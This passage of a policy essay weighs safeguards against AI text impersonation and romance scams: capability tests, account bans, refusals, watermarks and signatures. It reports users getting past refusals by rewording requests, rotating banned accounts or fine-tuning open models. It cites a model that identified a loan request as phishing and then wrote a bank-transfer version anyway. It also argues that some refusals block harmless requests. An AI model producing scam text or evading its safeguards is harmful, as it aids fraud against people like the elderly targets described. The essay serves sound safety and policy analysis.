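The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban has applied since February 2025 and does cover text. It probably changes little for scammers, who are already breaking fraud law.

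### The argument that text deserves more attention

*It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) argues that researchers and lawmakers worry about faked images and voices but neglect faked writing. People can now fine-tune a small open model on someone's emails using consumer hardware. In one study the paper cites, evaluators judged messages from a model trained on 75 emails to be genuine more than half the time, even though they had been told to be suspicious. Iofinova and colleagues don't give the rate for real emails, so it is hard to know how convincing the imitations were. Still, the result suggests that the verification studies by Zeng and Nini and by Gupta and Ishihara, which used only prompts, may understate what a determined impostor can do.

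They also point out that such a fraud has two victims, the person who receives the message and the person whose style it imitates. The person imitated has little legal protection. A 2024 California law on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness does not cover writing style, and a US rule against impersonation in commerce covers people posing as businesses but not as someone's friend.

This argument is strongest when a model impersonates a real individual, who can be harmed along with the person deceived. If the model invents a pensioner from Akron, no such person exists to complain, although real people in Akron may find that strangers trust them less.

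One objection to Iofinova and colleagues' view is that fine-tuning doesn't make existing scams worse. They reply that the threat is credible enough to act on before anyone has measured it. That is a reasonable basis for precautions that take little effort, such as better measurement, but a weak one for restrictions that would burden honest users. They recommend both kinds of measure: better ways of estimating how much text an imitation requires, and controls on who may download models along with more training of models to refuse harmful requests.

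### The same letter in a novel and in a scam

Suppose someone asks a model for this:

> Write a letter from Callum, a widowed engineer on a North Sea oil rig, to Margaret, whom he met online. A storm has delayed his visit again. He's from Dundee and should sound like it.

In a novel, the reader knows that Margaret and Callum are both characters. If the novel is about a romance scam, the author will later need the letter where Callum asks for money.

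In a real scam, Margaret is 71 and has been waiting for this visit since March. The letter is meant to keep her trust until a later message asks for money, and it contains no request for money or suspicious link. A developer that checks the letter for signs of fraud will find none, because the wording is the same whether or not the letter is part of a scam.

Anthropic's rules allow the novelist's use, but the scammer's breaks the rules on fake personas and fraud. The AI Act would require the developer to mark both letters as machine-made. It would not require the novelist or the scammer to label them, because neither a love story nor a private letter informs the public on a matter of public interest.

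Suppose 1,000 people ask for such a letter and ten of them are scammers. If a filter refuses 80% of the scammers and 5% of everyone else, it stops eight scammers and about 50 honest writers, so 86% of its refusals are mistakes. Some of the eight scammers will try again, falsely claiming to be writing a novel.

The rest of the account's activity is much better evidence of intent than the request alone. A novelist revises the letter and moves on to the next chapter, while a scammer comes back with Margaret's reply, and perhaps replies from thirty other women, and wants to answer them all that evening. This isn't proof, since a novelist might be writing a book made up entirely of letters.

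### Testing for impersonation before release

Developers could track impersonation as a capability and set a threshold for it. The best argument for this is that a developer would learn what a model can do before releasing it to the public, and would already have committed to a response. Gupta and Ishihara's advice to repeat such tests regularly applies to groups as well as individuals. The Imitation Game already offers a measure, and a developer could set the threshold where a model passes as a group member clearly more often than untrained human outsiders do.

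The developer could meet such a target by making the model worse at dialect, which would harm people who need that ability for subtitles, translation, language lessons and dialogue for characters who don't speak the standard language. Linguists also need it to study what models have learned. Many speakers of African American English want a chatbot to use standard English or to let them choose, but offering that choice requires a model that can write the dialect properly. Speakers of small dialects such as Meenzerisch already get the least from language models and would lose the most.

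A better test would measure whether a model can maintain a false identity when people who really have that identity question it. Scammers need this ability and video game designers might, but translators do not. If a model reaches the threshold, developers should monitor accounts more closely rather than restrict the model's use of dialect.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem. A threshold binds only the developer that adopts it, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release would matter more for a new open model than for a closed one, because the open model's developer will have no accounts to ban later. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models have the same ability with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for one company, since its release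 then adds little risk, but if every developer reasons this way, a single careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

Publishing the test could also help impostors by showing them which model to use and giving them a score to improve. The risk is greater with an automated scorer, because an impostor could run it on a million drafts overnight but could not have a panel of Akron residents judge that many. Developers could therefore publish their methods and overall results while keeping automated scorers and the most successful texts private. Complete secrecy would also have a drawback, because people may need to know about the capability to guard against it. In Kirk's experiments, Scottish listeners became more cautious about synthetic voices only when they learned that AI could produce their accents and dialects.

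### Bans and refusals

Banning accounts does far less damage to honest uses, because the developer can act against deception without restricting dialect or fiction. It also needs no public benchmark. However, banned users return. Anthropic describes one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and expects him to try to open more. Bans also come after at least some of the harm is done, and they don't stop impostors who run open models themselves.

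The main appeal of refusals is that they come before any harm occurs. Iofinova and colleagues tested them by asking each of five models from 2024 for an angry resignation email, a confession of stealing from a friend, a plea to parents to promote an online shop, and an urgent request for a loan from a traveller. ChatGPT, Gemini and two open models complied with all four requests, though ChatGPT first asked for confirmation that the resignation email should be angry. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the shop promotion but not the resignation or the confession. It identified the loan request as phishing, then wrote a version that replaced the suspicious payment link with a request for a bank transfer.

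Iofinova and colleagues take these results as evidence that safeguards are largely missing. The results could equally be evidence that refusal is the wrong safeguard, since people do resign in anger and confess to friends, and refusing to help them protects nobody. Newer models may judge such requests better, but they still can't tell whether the person typing is Michael's employee.

Users can also respond to a refusal by negotiating. When Claude declined some requests from the operator of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, the operator proposed milder wording and kept building it. Fine-tuning an open model can remove refusals altogether, sometimes without the user intending it. A public benchmark of refusals would show impostors which wordings models accept.

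### Labels and signatures

Labels and hidden marks on AI-generated text give readers more information without restricting what people write. A clear label could help dialect speakers tell a neighbour's post from a machine's imitation. But it can also count against an honest person who uses a chatbot only to write fluent English.

Watermarks work poorly on the texts that matter most here. A text watermark is usually a slight statistical preference for certain words. Software can detect it reliably only in texts much longer than the Akron comment. Rewording can remove it, and someone who runs an open model can often leave it out. Iofinova and colleagues suggest putting a slightly different mark in each downloaded copy of a model's weights. This might help investigators trace an unauthorised copy to whoever leaked it, but someone reading a forum comment would not see the mark.

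Digital signatures let honest people prove that a message is theirs. In *Panza* (2024), Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a tool that writes emails in its user's style, acknowledged that others could misuse it, and recommended signatures as protection. Signatures work whatever model the impostor uses, and publishing a benchmark doesn't weaken them. A grandmother whose grandson signs his messages has good reason to doubt an unsigned one in his name. Iofinova and colleagues agree that signatures would help but note that few people use them, and that an acquaintance with access to someone's phone could sign messages in that person's name.

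Signatures do little against invented people. If an invented pensioner from Akron signed every post, the signatures would prove only that the same person or machine had posted them all. Users would need some authority to confirm their age or home town, and a real survivor of abuse who posts under a pseudonym may not want that.

### No special treatment

The remaining option is to add no rules specific to impersonation and rely on fraud laws and platforms' general rules. This avoids all three objections, since novelists, researchers and dialect speakers lose nothing, the law applies whichever model a fraudster used, and nobody has to publish a benchmark. The campaigns OpenAI exposed also give this option some support, because their operators struggled mainly to reach an audience, and better imitation would not have solved that.

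But fraud law depends on finding the fraudster, who may be in another country, and courts can seldom recover Margaret's savings. An influence campaign may not count as fraud at all. The case for no special treatment also depends on models adding little to what human impostors could already do. That may be true today for some groups and false for others, and without regular tests, which no developer seems to publish, nobody would know when it stopped being true.
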